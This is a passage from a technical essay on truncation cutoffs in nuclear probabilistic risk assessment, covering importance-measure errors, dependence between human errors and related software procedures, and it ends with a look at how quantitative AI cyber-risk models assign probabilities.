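| High-pressure core spray | 569 | 2.50e-2 | 2.50e-2 | +0.03% |
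| Two trains for removing residual heat | 1,946 | 7.83e-4 | 7.77e-4 | +0.72% |
| All emergency core cooling systems | 3,650 | 2.31e-8 | 2.20e-8 | +5.05% |

All three results are too high, so double counting added more than truncation removed. We can't tell from these results how much truncation removed, because the two errors partly cancel. For instance, if double counting had added 7% to the last result, truncation could have removed about 2%.

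The Leibstadt model was also a favourable case, because its analysts had deliberately avoided high basic event probabilities, which make double counting worse. Nusbaumer concluded that the conventional method is accurate for accidents that begin inside the plant but fails for external hazards such as strong earthquakes, where many components are likely to fail together.

### Why large models still need a cutoff

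The size of a BDD depends heavily on the order in which it tests the basic events. Suppose a system has 20 pairs of components and fails if both members of any pair fail. If the BDD tests the two members of each pair one after the other, it needs 40 nodes (the points at which it tests an event). If it tests the first member of every pair before any of the second members, it needs a separate path for every possible combination of failed first members, which takes more than two million nodes.

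A good order is obvious when the events form separate pairs. But in a nuclear plant, one power supply or cooling line may serve many systems, and an order that suits one system may be bad for another. Finding the best order is an NP-complete problem, so no known method stays fast as the number of events grows, and programs rely on rules of thumb.

Nusbaumer's separate diagrams for the two trains that remove residual heat had 2,310 and 14,232 nodes, with a good order for each. Because the trains share events, the best combined diagram had 56,120 nodes, more than three times as many as the two separate diagrams together. The diagram for all the emergency cooling systems had over 1.5 million nodes, and Nusbaumer achieved this only by letting 30 events appear in duplicate. It covered one complete accident sequence, while a full plant model has many.

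Current programs often use BDDs for a smaller task. *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2026) describes how RiskSpectrum, a commercial PRA program, builds the diagram from the list of cut sets instead of from the fault tree. The most probable cut sets, which account for nearly all of the total, go into the BDD. For the rest, the program uses SAPHIRE's default approximation, which treats the cut sets as independent. The user can limit the number of nodes in the BDD, and if it exceeds the limit, the program moves more cut sets from the BDD to the approximation.

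For a given initiating event, let Q be the probability of core damage from the BDD part and R the probability from the approximate part. The program normally combines them as Q + (1 − Q) × R and multiplies the result by the event's frequency.

This works well when R is very small, as it usually is for equipment failures inside the plant. In a strong earthquake, many components have a high probability of failure, and thousands of cut sets may each be likely to occur. The BDD then reaches its limit before covering most of the total, so R is large.

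The problem is worse if the model contains events that exclude each other, such as two different states of the same component. The program then has to use the sum Q + R to avoid underestimating the risk. If Q is 0.7 and R is 0.5, the normal formula gives 0.85, but the sum gives 1.2, which is impossible for a probability.

Bäckström and colleagues propose a third group of cut sets between the other two. The program bundles these into modules, calculates each module approximately, and inserts the modules into the BDD at positions that account for which events are mutually exclusive. Only a negligible remainder stays outside the diagram. They derive the method algebraically but report no results for a plant.

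These improvements reduce double counting in the retained list, but they do not restore the cut sets that the solver dropped, because the BDD never includes them. They can even make the final result less cautious, since the overestimate from double counting no longer offsets the loss from truncation. To recover the missing cut sets, an analyst still has to lower the cutoff or solve the fault tree itself exactly.

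## Two studies of cutoffs and importance rankings

A cutoff that barely changes the CDF can still put basic events in the wrong order of importance, mainly when they are ranked by RAW. In the 2000s, two research efforts looked for cutoffs that would protect the ranking as well as the CDF. One was by Marko Čepin at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, and the other was by a French group at the Troyes University of Technology and the utility EDF.

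### How one small cut set can double the total

Suppose an event with probability q belongs to a cut set with probability p. The RAW calculation assumes that the event is certain, which raises the cut set's probability to p/q. But the solver has already applied the cutoff to p, so each dropped cut set containing the event could have added up to cutoff/q to the total in that calculation.

In a hypothetical plant with a CDF of 1e-5 per year and a cutoff of 1e-11, an initiating event that happens once in ten years leads to core damage if a valve sticks (probability 1e-6) and a backup fails (probability just under 1e-4). The frequency of this cut set is 0.1 × 1e-6 × 1e-4, or just under 1e-11, so the solver drops it, which lowers the calculated CDF by 0.0001%. But if the valve is certain to stick, the cut set's frequency rises to nearly 1e-5, which about doubles the plant's CDF. If the valve appears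 in no other cut set, its true RAW is therefore about 2, but the program reports 1.

The size of the possible error depends on q. The table uses the same CDF and cutoff, and assumes that the dropped cut sets are just under the cutoff.

| Probability of the event (q) | Most that one dropped cut set can add if the event is certain | RAW hidden by one dropped cut set | Dropped cut sets needed to hide a RAW of 2 |
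|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-3 | 1e-8 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1e-4 | 1e-7 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1e-5 | 1e-6 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1e-6 | 1e-5 | 1 | 1 |

Truncation affects FV less than RAW, because the formula for FV does not divide by q. The valve's true FV is 1e-11 / 1e-5, or one millionth, and the program reports zero. In general, if the cutoff removes a share s of the total, no event's FV can be wrong by more than s. Because RAW = 1 − FV + FV/q, an error of s in FV becomes an error of up to about s/q in RAW. If only 0.1% of the total is missing, the RAW of an event with a probability of 1e-4 could be too low by 10. An error that large would require every lost cut set to contain that event, which is unlikely, but a stable CDF does not rule it out.

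Truncation can also affect FV. The nuclear standard treats an FV of 0.005, or 0.5% of the total, as significant, and a cutoff that removed 5% of the total would remove ten times that amount.

An event that appears only in dropped cut sets, like the pressure switch in the burst tank example, has an FV of 0 and a RAW of 1, which puts it at the bottom of both rankings. If the valve belongs to ten dropped cut sets like the one above, its true RAW is about 11. A pump with a failure probability of 0.01 and an FV of 0.05 has a RAW of 5.95, so the valve should rank above it. The retained list puts the pump near the top and omits the valve, although only 0.001% of the CDF is missing.

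The errors in RAW that Choi and Cho found by random sampling were much milder than this.

### Cutoffs tied to the total

*Truncation Error Evaluation for Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Choi, 2002) describes how programs usually calculate an event's RAW from the retained cut sets. They add up the cut sets that contain the event, divide that sum by the event's probability, and add the cut sets that do not contain it. They then divide the result by the total for all retained cut sets. Dividing by a small probability magnifies the contribution of retained cut sets that contain the event, but it cannot restore those that were truncated.

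Choi notes a warning in NRC guidance that the choice of cutoff may strongly affect the total when an event is assumed certain. He also reproduces example cutoffs from a peer-review guide by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American nuclear industry's association. The guide sets the cutoff relative to the plant's CDF and recommends lower values when more depends on the result. If the cutoff is a fraction f of the CDF, one dropped cut set can hide up to f/q of an event's RAW. The last column, calculated from this formula, gives the event probability at which a single dropped cut set can hide a RAW of 2.

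| Use of the assessment | Cutoff below this fraction of CDF | Event probability at which one cut set can hide a RAW of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities among licensing issues | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Ranking valves, planning inspections and tests, grading quality assurance | 0.0001 | 1e-4 |
| Risk-based operating limits, quality categories for equipment | 0.00001 | 1e-5 |

For a plant with a CDF of 1e-5, the strictest of these cutoffs is 1e-10, ten times higher than the cutoff in the valve example. An analyst who used this cutoff to sort equipment into quality categories could trust the RAW of an ordinary pump far more than the RAW of a component with a failure probability of one in a million.

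### Čepin's stricter limits

In *Analysis of truncation limit in probabilistic safety assessment*, Čepin (2005) proposed a method that sets lower cutoffs than the guidance documents of the time. He concluded that models with more basic events need cutoffs below the recommended ones to give more accurate results. A rule based only on the CDF does not account for the number of basic events.

The number of events matters because a larger model usually has more cut sets just below any given cutoff. Suppose two models have the same CDF of 1e-5 and the same cutoff of 1e-11, and both contain an event with a probability of 1e-4. In the smaller model, the event belongs to 20 dropped cut sets that average 5e-12. Their total is 1e-10, which rises to 1e-6 if the event is certain, so its RAW is too low by 0.1. In the larger model, the event belongs to 2,000 such cut sets and its RAW is too low by 10,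 although only 0.1% of the CDF is missing.

Čepin measured the improvement by the relative error of the importance measures, which is the difference between the truncated and accurate values divided by the accurate value. For the valve with a true RAW of 2 and a reported RAW of 1, the relative error is 50%. Čepin's earlier conference paper, *Method for Setting up the Truncation Limit of Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2004), reports that the method could reduce these errors by more than a factor of ten in its examples. For the valve, such a reduction would raise the reported RAW to at least 1.9.

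Some improvement was expected because any lower cutoff restores cut sets, but an improvement this large means that the usual limits had left large errors in the importance measures of those examples. We cannot infer from it how often such errors occur in plant models generally.

The 2005 article also connects the errors to regulatory decisions. Under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, a proposed change to equipment may look acceptable with one cutoff and unacceptable with a lower one. Čepin argues that stricter limits would prevent such reversals.

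A reversal can happen even when the CDF looks complete. Suppose a plant owner wants to service a component while the reactor is running, making it unavailable an extra 5% of the time. Its ordinary failure probability is 0.001, and the plant's CDF is 1e-5 per year. If the component were certain to be unavailable, the CDF calculated from the retained list would rise by 1.6e-5 per year. The change would therefore add 5% of that, or 8e-7 per year, which the NRC considers very small.

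Now suppose the cutoff has removed 1,600 cut sets that contain the component and average 5e-12 each. They add up to 8e-9, or 0.08% of the CDF. With the component unavailable they add up to 8e-6, so the true rise is 2.4e-5 and the change would add 1.2e-6 per year. That exceeds the NRC's threshold of 1e-6 for a very small increase, and the owner's convergence check would not have revealed it.

### A separate decision for each cut set

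Lowering the cutoff for the whole model also brings back cut sets that matter neither to the total nor to any ranking. The French group instead tried to keep only those that an importance calculation might need.

In their 2006 conference paper *How to build an adequate set of minimal cut sets*, Duflot, Bérenguer and colleagues wrote that a list good enough for the baseline risk is suitable only for studying small changes in the probabilities of basic events. It may be inadequate for RAW, or for the Birnbaum measure, which is the amount by which the total risk rises when an event goes from impossible to certain. If an analyst doubles the probability of an event, the probabilities of the dropped cut sets that contain it also double, and a negligible loss stays negligible. If the analyst raises the event's probability from one in a million to 1, the probabilities of those cut sets grow by a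 factor of a million.

Three years later, Duflot, Bérenguer and colleagues (2009) published the full method in *A min cut-set-wise truncation procedure for importance measures computation*. The method applies two thresholds to each cut set. The first is absolute, like an ordinary cutoff. The second is relative and concerns what they call the cut set's potential probability, which probably means the probability the cut set would have if one of its events were certain.

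On that reading, with a CDF of 1e-5 and an absolute threshold of 1e-10, a rule of this kind could keep every cut set above the threshold, plus any that would reach 1% of the CDF, or 1e-7, if its least likely event were certain.

| Cut set | Frequency | Least likely event | Frequency if that event is certain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2e-10 | 0.02 | 1e-8 | Keep: above 1e-10 |
| Y | 5e-11 | 1e-6 | 5e-5 | Keep: above 1e-7 if the event is certain |
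| Z | 5e-11 | 0.01 | 5e-9 | Drop |

Y and Z have the same frequency, so an ordinary cutoff would keep both or drop both. But Y can raise the RAW of its least likely event by 5, while Z cannot raise any event's RAW by more than 0.0005.

An ordinary cutoff would have to be 1e-13 to keep every cut set that would reach 1e-7 if an event with a probability of 1e-6 were certain to happen. In the NRC's model of an American plant, lowering the cutoff from 1e-10 to 1e-13 added about 426,000 cut sets. Of these, the two-threshold rule would keep only the ones that combine a sufficiently unlikely event with likely ones.

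Such a rule also lets the solver discard partial combinations safely. The potential probability is the product of all the factors except the smallest, and adding an event can never increase it. If a partial combination falls below both thresholds, so will every cut set built from it. The solver must keep more partial combinations than with the absolute threshold alone, because it can no longer discard one just because it contains a very unlikely event.

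Duflot and colleagues tested their procedure on EDF's complete model of core damage at a 900-megawatt nuclear plant. For the same accuracy, it produced a significantly smaller set of cut sets than the alternative. An analyst can use this one set to estimate the importance measures of any basic event with the desired accuracy. The test supports the method's efficiency on one full-scale model. It compared only the sizes of the sets and did not measure how many components existing plant assessments have put in the wrong category.

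If the second threshold works this way, it protects the measures for only one event at a time. A cut set containing two events with probabilities of 1e-8 each would have a potential probability of at most 1e-8, so the rule in the table would drop it. The list would be inadequate for an analyst who wanted to know what happens if both events are certain.

### Reusing the list or solving again

An analyst who wants a better RAW than an ordinary retained list gives can set the event to TRUE in the fault tree and solve the whole model again. The solver then treats the event as having already happened, removes it from the logic and applies the cutoff to the resulting frequencies.

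For the valve with a probability of 1e-6, solving again with the valve already stuck and a cutoff of 1e-11 keeps every cut set whose frequency then exceeds 1e-11. The ones that contain the valve had frequencies above 1e-17 in the original model. Solving again therefore has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by a factor of a million for those cut sets alone. The new total still omits cut sets below the cutoff, and the analyst can test it with a separate convergence check.

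The two procedures differ in whether the program goes back to the fault tree, but analysts' terms for them are easy to confuse. In its handbook on operational events, the NRC contrasts setting an event to TRUE in SAPHIRE, which makes the program generate new cut sets, with requantifying the existing cut sets with a new probability. When Weglian advises analysts to requantify "the model" with an event at 1.0, he means the first procedure, even though he gives a number rather than TRUE.

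The NRC tells its analysts to use TRUE in nearly all cases for components that have actually failed. One reason is that this setting can produce new cut sets. Another is that the failure of one pump may be a sign that a similar pump has the same defect, and the program can estimate that possibility properly only with the TRUE setting.

More exact arithmetic on the retained list does not make up for the discarded cut sets. *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2024) describes how RiskSpectrum calculates its risk increase factor, another name for RAW. The software sets the event to 1 in the list of cut sets and recalculates the list's probability, with a BDD if necessary.

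They also show that two common versions of FV differ when the program does more than add the cut sets' probabilities. Suppose a system fails if any two of its three parts fail, and each part fails with a probability of 0.1. The probability that a cut set containing a given part occurs is 68% of the system's failure probability, but making that part perfect would reduce the system's failure probability by 64%. Bäckström and colleagues prefer the second figure because it measures how much the part contributes. The cutoff can distort FV far more than the choice of formula does, since both versions give zero for an event that is no longer on the list.

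Reusing the list can also make RAW too high. Weglian's tutorial has a tree with five cut sets: A alone, B with E, C with D and E, C with D and F, and B with C and F. If E is certain, B becomes a cut set by itself, and so does C with D. The cut sets B with C and F and C with D and F are then no longer minimal. Leaving them on the list counts some accidents twice, so Weglian recommends removing them.

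Solving again can also introduce errors, because many programs correct cut sets after solving, using rules that depend on particular events. In an example from Weglian, a rule applies to cut sets that contain both a pump failure while running and an operator error. The pump ran for a while before it failed, which gave the operator more time, so the rule substitutes a lower probability of error. If the analyst sets the pump failure to TRUE, it disappears from the cut sets, and the rule may not apply, which would leave the operator error at its higher probability. The NRC warns that SAPHIRE skips such rules if it solves the model in a single pass, and recommends the slower multi-pass method for most cases.

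The two procedures differ most in computing time. A program can calculate the RAW of every event from a saved list with a few additions and divisions. Solving again means running the full model once per event. At one minute per run, a model with 3,000 basic events would take 50 hours, and the analyst would have to repeat the work after each revision of the model.

Lowering the cutoff once for all events may take less work, if the model is small enough. In Choi's test tree with 677 basic events, going from 1e-10 to 1e-14 made the list 23 times longer and raised the total by 0.06%. For an event with a probability of 1e-6, dropping one cut set could lower the calculated RAW by at most 0.4 at the first cutoff and 0.00004 at the second. A modern computer can easily handle the longer list, which has about 51,000 cut sets. But the NRC's plant model already had more than 400,000 at a cutoff of 1e-13.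 If the number kept tripling with each further factor of ten, it would reach about 35 million at 1e-17.

A sensible compromise is to solve again only for low-probability events. In the example with a CDF of 1e-5 and a cutoff of 1e-11, it takes 10,000 dropped cut sets to hide a RAW of 2 for an event with a probability of 0.01, so the analyst can usually skip solving again for such events. The analyst should select the candidates from the full model, since the events that most need checking may not appear on the retained list.

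### Whether a misranked event matters

One objection is that the events the cutoff pushes down the ranking contribute almost nothing to the present risk. The valve's cut set accounts for a millionth of the CDF, so making the valve perfect would not make the plant noticeably safer. An engineer with a limited budget should spend it on events with a high FV.

This is a good answer if the aim is to reduce risk, but plant owners and regulators use RAW to decide which components need strict treatment and which can safely be treated less strictly. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from an advisory committee, describes the procedure. Analysts sort components into categories by importance, usually with FV and RAW, then decide on the special requirements for each category. They do not calculate how those requirements affect the CDF.

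A component's failure probability may be low partly because of the testing and quality controls that a low ranking would remove. If the valve's failure probability rises from 1e-6 to 0.001 after the owner relaxes them, the frequency of its cut set rises from 1e-11 to 1e-8 per year. This is still only 0.1% of the CDF, so the objection still holds for a single valve. But an owner who sorts equipment by category relaxes the requirements for many components at once. A hundred such valves, each in a different cut set, would add 1e-6 per year, or 10% of the CDF.

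The increase is steeper if two of the relaxed components belong to the same cut set. Suppose the initiating event occurs 0.1 times per year and leads to core damage if two valves both stick, each with a probability of 1e-6. The frequency of this cut set is 1e-13 per year. If both probabilities rise to 0.001, the frequency rises a millionfold, to 1e-7. Solving the model again with one valve at a time set to TRUE would restore this cut set, but each valve's RAW would be only 1.01, far below the usual threshold of 2. To find such a pair, the analyst has to set both events to TRUE together.

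## Human-error combinations: raising the estimates before the cutoff applies

Nuclear analysts routinely raise the estimated probabilities of many operator errors at once. During an accident, operators may have to start a backup pump, open a valve or switch to another water supply, and a PRA has a basic event for the failure of each action. The probabilities come from human reliability analysis, which depends heavily on judgement. A cut set can contain several operator errors, and the solver multiplies their probabilities as if the errors were independent, which they may not be.

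### Why the product is too small

Suppose an initiating event occurs 0.1 times per year and leads to core damage if one component fails and the operators make three errors. If each of these four failures has a probability of 0.001, the cut set has a frequency of 1e-13 per year, so a solver with a cutoff of 1e-11 drops it.

But the same crew may be responsible for all three actions and use the same instruments. If a misunderstanding of the accident caused the first error, it makes the next one more likely. The NRC's handbook on operational events attributes this dependence to a wrong idea of the situation that persists from one action to the next. Misleading instruments or a resemblance to a more familiar accident can sustain that idea, and a new alarm or a change of shift can end it. Extra time doesn't always help, since the operators at Three Mile Island had many hours and still made mistakes.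 The NRC adds that two errors are not dependent merely because they appear in the same cut set.

The usual formulas come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula that converts q, the probability of an error considered alone, into the probability of that error once the preceding one has occurred. The table applies the formulas to the second and third errors in the example and leaves the first at 0.001.

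| Dependence | Probability after a previous error | Value for q = 0.001 | Frequency of the cut set per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | q | 0.001 | 1e-13 |
| Low | (1 + 19q)/20 | 0.051 | 2.6e-10 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6q)/7 | 0.144 | 2.1e-9 |
| High | (1 + q)/2 | 0.5005 | 2.5e-8 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1e-7 |

With high dependence, the cut set's frequency is about 250,000 times the value calculated by assuming the errors are independent. Even with low dependence, it is 26 times the cutoff, so the analyst can tell that the solver should have kept the cut set without knowing the exact level of dependence.

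Each formula is a weighted average of q and 1, and the weight on 1 is 5% for low dependence, 14% for moderate and 50% for high. With low dependence, the result therefore can't fall below 0.05, however small q is. As a result, assuming independence underestimates the combination by a larger factor when the individual estimates are small. If each of the three errors had a probability of 1e-4, low dependence would make the combination 250,000 times more likely than the independent product, compared with 2,600 times in the table.

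The weights are poorly supported. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write that Swain and Guttmann chose them without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate the weights from student operators' errors on a simplified reactor simulator. For the eight pairs of actions they list, the estimates range from 20% to 100%, but each rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. The list also leaves out pairs that never failed together, whose estimates would be zero, so it makes dependence look stronger than it is.

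Some researchers doubt that one error causes another. *Enhancement of Industry Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Tools* (Vedros, Boring and colleagues, 2021), an Idaho National Laboratory report, describes the argument that the idea comes from the risk literature and has no corresponding evidence in psychology. Errors may instead occur together because shared conditions, such as stress or poor training, make several of them likely at once. If so, multiplying the probabilities as if the errors were independent can still give far too small a result, unless the analyst has already raised each estimate to allow for those conditions.

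### Finding the combinations before the solver drops them

According to *Human Reliability Dependency Analysis and Model Integration Process* (Grobbelaar, Hirt and colleagues, 2014), the ASME/ANS standard requires analysts to identify combinations of operator errors (QU-C1) and evaluate them for dependence (QU-C2). The paper stresses that analysts must do this before truncation, because they cannot assess a combination that the solver has already dropped. To keep the combinations above the cutoff, analysts solve the model with high error probabilities, then replace these with realistic values.

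Grobbelaar and colleagues describe the procedure for two programs from the Electric Power Research Institute. Most American plant owners use CAFTA for their PRAs, and the HRA Calculator estimates the probability of operator errors.

1. The analyst sets every operator error that could follow an initiating event to 1.0. The solver then runs with a high cutoff, such as 1e-6, and with successively lower ones until it reaches the level at which the ordinary model converges, such as 1e-12. The cut set in the example now has a frequency of 0.1 × 0.001, or 1e-4, and stays on the list.
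2. If the model is too large to solve this way, the analyst lowers the errors by 0.1 at a time, though never below their own estimates. Grobbelaar and colleagues advise against values under 0.1, because the solver may then find too few combinations.
3. The HRA Calculator extracts the combinations from the cut sets and assigns levels of dependence by fixed rules. The analyst can rank the combinations by importance and examine individual ones in the cut sets where they occur.
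4. The software writes a rule for each combination, which gives any cut set containing it the right joint probability. In the example, this is 2.5e-4 for the three errors together. Only one rule can act on each cut set, so the rules for the largest combinations come first. Otherwise, a rule for two errors could act on a cut set with three and leave the third uncorrected.
5. The analyst solves the model again with the errors still raised, applies the rules, and only then applies the cutoff to the corrected frequencies. The usual convergence check follows. If a combination without a rule appears, its errors stay at 1.0 and may inflate the total, so the analyst returns to step 3.

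Setting the human-error probabilities to 1.0 is safe because no joint probability can exceed 1. If the solver drops a cut set in that run, its true frequency is below the cutoff, however strongly the errors depend on one another. The analyst doesn't need good estimates of the error probabilities at this stage, so the method would also suit events in an AI risk model whose probabilities are guesses.

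In step 5, values of 1.0 would protect every combination equally well but slow the calculation, so the software searches for lower "seed" values that still protect them all. Grobbelaar and colleagues give an example with three errors whose separate probabilities are 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.01. Treated as independent, the errors have a joint probability of 1e-8, but the dependence analysis raises it to 3e-4. If each error has a seed value of 0.067, the cube root of 3e-4, the product before truncation equals the corrected probability. The solver will therefore drop a cut set with this combination only if its corrected frequency is below the cutoff.

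In a real model, one error may belong to hundreds of combinations. The software starts with every error probability at 1.0 and lowers them repeatedly, checking each time that no combination's product has fallen below that combination's joint probability.

Vedros and colleagues describe a weaker version of the procedure for SAPHIRE. Analysts raise the human-error probabilities to between 0.1 and 1.0 to find the combinations, but return them to their ordinary values before the final run. The cutoff can then remove some of those combinations before the rules are applied. This causes the estimated 1% loss of CDF in the NRC's own plant model.

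### How many combinations appear

Grobbelaar and colleagues report results for two plant models.

| | Model with 89 operator errors | Model with 160 operator errors |
|---|---|---|
| Value given to the errors | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Cutoff | 1e-12 | 1e-11 |
| Cut sets | 1,584,636 | 1,317,312 |
| Combinations of errors | 1,292 | 24,331 |

The analysts could not solve the larger model at a cutoff of 1e-12 with all error probabilities set to 1.0, so they lowered the probabilities and raised the cutoff. The model still produced 19 times as many combinations. Only 12,720 pairs can be formed from 160 errors, so at least 11,600 of the combinations must contain three or more errors.

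The true number may be higher, because even with each error set to 0.1, the solver could drop a cut set whose corrected frequency is well above the cutoff. For example, four errors at 0.1 have a product of 1e-4. If each has a probability of 0.01 alone and they are highly dependent, their joint probability is 0.0013, which is 13 times as high. Grobbelaar and colleagues' final check for combinations without a rule catches some of these cut sets, because it may use higher seed values than the first search.

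### How much the total can change

An alternative to raising the human-error probabilities is to lower the cutoff. Krcal, Wang and Bäckström (2022), in *Implementation of Conditional Quantification in RiskSpectrum*, tested this on a plant-sized model with more than 200 rules for dependent errors. They could not solve the model with all the error probabilities set to 1, so they left them at their ordinary values, lowered the cutoff by a factor of 1,000 and applied the rules afterwards. They compared this approach with a new RiskSpectrum feature that accounts for dependence while generating the cut sets.

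| Method | Cutoff | Cut sets | Total | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules applied afterwards | 1e-12 | 619,311 | 8.8e-5 | 8.6 hours |
| Dependence included during solving | 1e-9 | 18,232 | 6.0e-4 | 3.9 hours |

The new method gave a total nearly seven times higher with 3% as many cut sets. A lower cutoff may still miss important combinations. For example, a cutoff of 1e-12 would still discard the cut set in the three-error example, which is at 1e-13.

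However, we can't attribute the whole difference to truncation. The rules in the slower run corrected only one dependence per cut set, so they also left the estimates for some retained cut sets too low. Krcal and colleagues acknowledge that this misused the rules and that analysts can fix it. They were testing software they develop themselves, and they did not compare it with the full procedure of raised values and seeds.

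Still, the gap between this result and the 1% loss in the NRC's model shows how much the effect varies. It depends on how many errors occur together, how small the separate estimates are and how much dependence the analysts assign, so a small loss at one plant is weak evidence that the loss will be small at another.

With the new feature, the analyst enters the probability of an error given that another has occurred, for instance by choosing a THERP level. While building cut sets, the solver gives each error a fixed value high enough that it cannot wrongly drop a cut set. Once a cut set is complete, the program calculates its frequency with the applicable conditional probabilities and discards it if that frequency is below the cutoff. This avoids the long list of separate rules, but the analyst still has to decide which errors depend on which.

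### Minimum values for combinations

Analysts also set a minimum for the joint probability of several errors. The NRC handbook cites a recommended minimum of 1e-5 for a cut set with more than one operator error. This minimum was meant mainly to make analysts consider dependence, and they may go lower if they have good reason to think the errors have little or no connection. Guidance from the Electric Power Research Institute, which the NRC also cites, suggests minimums of 1e-5 for low dependence and 1e-6 for very low dependence. It requires no minimum for errors that meet its criteria for independence.

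At moderate or high dependence, the formulas usually give a joint probability above 1e-5. In the three-error example, it is 2.1e-5 at moderate dependence and 2.6e-6 at low dependence, so the minimum would raise only the low-dependence value.

The NRC recommends a minimum of 1e-5 for single errors too. At an estimated failure rate of one in a million attempts, causes of failure that would normally be negligible start to matter, so the estimate has to include them. The handbook allows a value as low as 1e-6 only for familiar, well-practised actions with ample time, several indications, a light workload and procedures that help operators notice their own mistakes.

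A minimum joint probability can keep a cut set in the results only if the analyst applies it before truncation. With a minimum of 1e-5, the example has a frequency of 0.1 × 1e-5 × 0.001, or 1e-9 per year, which is 100 times the cutoff. But if the solver first multiplies the separate error probabilities, it gets 1e-13 per year and drops the cut set, and applying the minimum afterwards cannot restore it.

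Practitioners disagree about whether a minimum is necessary after a detailed analysis. Grobbelaar and colleagues consider the systematic dependence rules sufficient for most applications, and would require a minimum only where analysts have not assessed dependence in detail. Vedros and colleagues describe a minimum, typically 1e-6, as general industry practice, and say it accounts for unknown conditions and approximations in the calculation. They estimate that 80% to 90% of combinations end up at this value, so in a model with 3,000 combinations, analysts may process 2,400 to 2,700 and then replace each result with the minimum.

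### The work involved, and attempts to reduce it

Vedros and colleagues suggest automatically assigning the minimum to combinations that matter little. They tried this on a model of a Westinghouse plant, keeping the original joint probabilities for the combinations with the highest FV and setting the rest to 1e-6. The CDF fell from 3.18e-5 to 3.08e-5 per year, or about 3%, and the computing time fell by half to two-thirds.

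A true minimum could only have raised the CDF, so the fall means that the test also replaced some joint probabilities above 1e-6. Other results changed more than the CDF did. For accidents that begin with a fire, the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material fell by 38%. Vedros and colleagues call the differences small and the approach viable, but an analyst using it would do better to keep any joint probability already above the minimum.

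Some models have more than 10,000 human-error combinations, while Vedros and colleagues give 1,000 to 3,000 as a practical target. Even a small change to the model can produce new combinations, so analysts have to repeat the whole procedure after each change. Fires and earthquakes add further combinations, since smoke or stress changes the probability of an error.

The analyst also needs to know which error comes first, which the list of cut sets does not show. Suppose two highly dependent errors have separate probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001. If the more likely error comes first, the joint probability is 0.01 × 0.50005, or about 0.005. If it comes second, the joint probability is 0.0001 × 0.505, or about 0.00005. The order changes the result by a factor of 100, and analysts may have to walk through the accident with plant operators to establish which error comes first. Vedros and colleagues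 add that the assessment is very subjective, and that analysts often override the software to assign a lower level of dependence.

One proposal is to assess dependence before solving the model, using the accident sequences to order the actions. This would miss errors that come from supporting systems, such as a failure to restore a broken component, because those errors do not belong to any particular sequence. To find them, the analyst would still solve each sequence with the error probabilities set high, such as at 0.9, but would examine in detail only the additional errors that might be strongly dependent on the others.

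The team also tried building each combination into the fault tree as a single event, the way analysts model a common cause that disables several pumps. In a test on accidents that begin with a ruptured steam generator tube, this method produced cut sets with the wrong combinations and put joint errors where only a single error belonged. Analysts had to examine the results more closely and write extra rules to correct them.

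## How published AI risk models assign small probabilities and leave scenarios out

Nuclear analysts can protect operator errors from the cutoff because those errors are already basic events in a detailed plant model. AI risk models are newer and much smaller. Their developers first have to decide which scenarios to include, and they get many of the probabilities by asking people. Few such models exist even for cyberattacks, according to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. The paper covers only worms that destroy data.

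### From a scenario to a number

One of the most detailed methods comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps: choosing scenarios, breaking each one into parts, estimating the risk without AI, selecting measurements of AI capability, estimating how the risk changes with those measurements, and combining the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

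The expected damage per year from each kind of attack is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. If 50 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each successful attempt does $1 million in damage, the expected damage is $10 million per year.

To estimate the probability of success, the team starts with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that hackers use, such as gaining access to a network or moving through it. It keeps the tactics that the attack needs. All of these must succeed, so they work like the inputs of an AND gate, and the model multiplies their probabilities. Experts estimate each tactic's probability assuming that the previous one has worked, so the product can allow for dependence, as the THERP formulas do for operator errors. If any one of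 several techniques would be enough to carry out a tactic, the model treats them as independent inputs of an OR gate.

The estimates without AI come mostly from incident data and case studies. Comparable data on attacks that use AI is scarce, so the team relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition exercises, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team picks five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. To link benchmark results to probabilities, it asks experts what value a factor would have if attackers had full access to an AI that could solve everything up to a given task.

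When the team ran its simulations in October 2025, the best scores it used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack), so the estimates for social engineering steps are extrapolations from technical tasks.

### How far the experts differed

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts worked on only one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a small company. It has ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to give 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated everything again.

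They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues point out that the probabilities may have varied less because they cannot exceed 1. Small probabilities can also look similar even when one is many times larger than the other. Guesses of 0.001 and 0.00001 differ by less than 0.001, but replacing one with the other changes the probability of the whole attack by a factor of 100.

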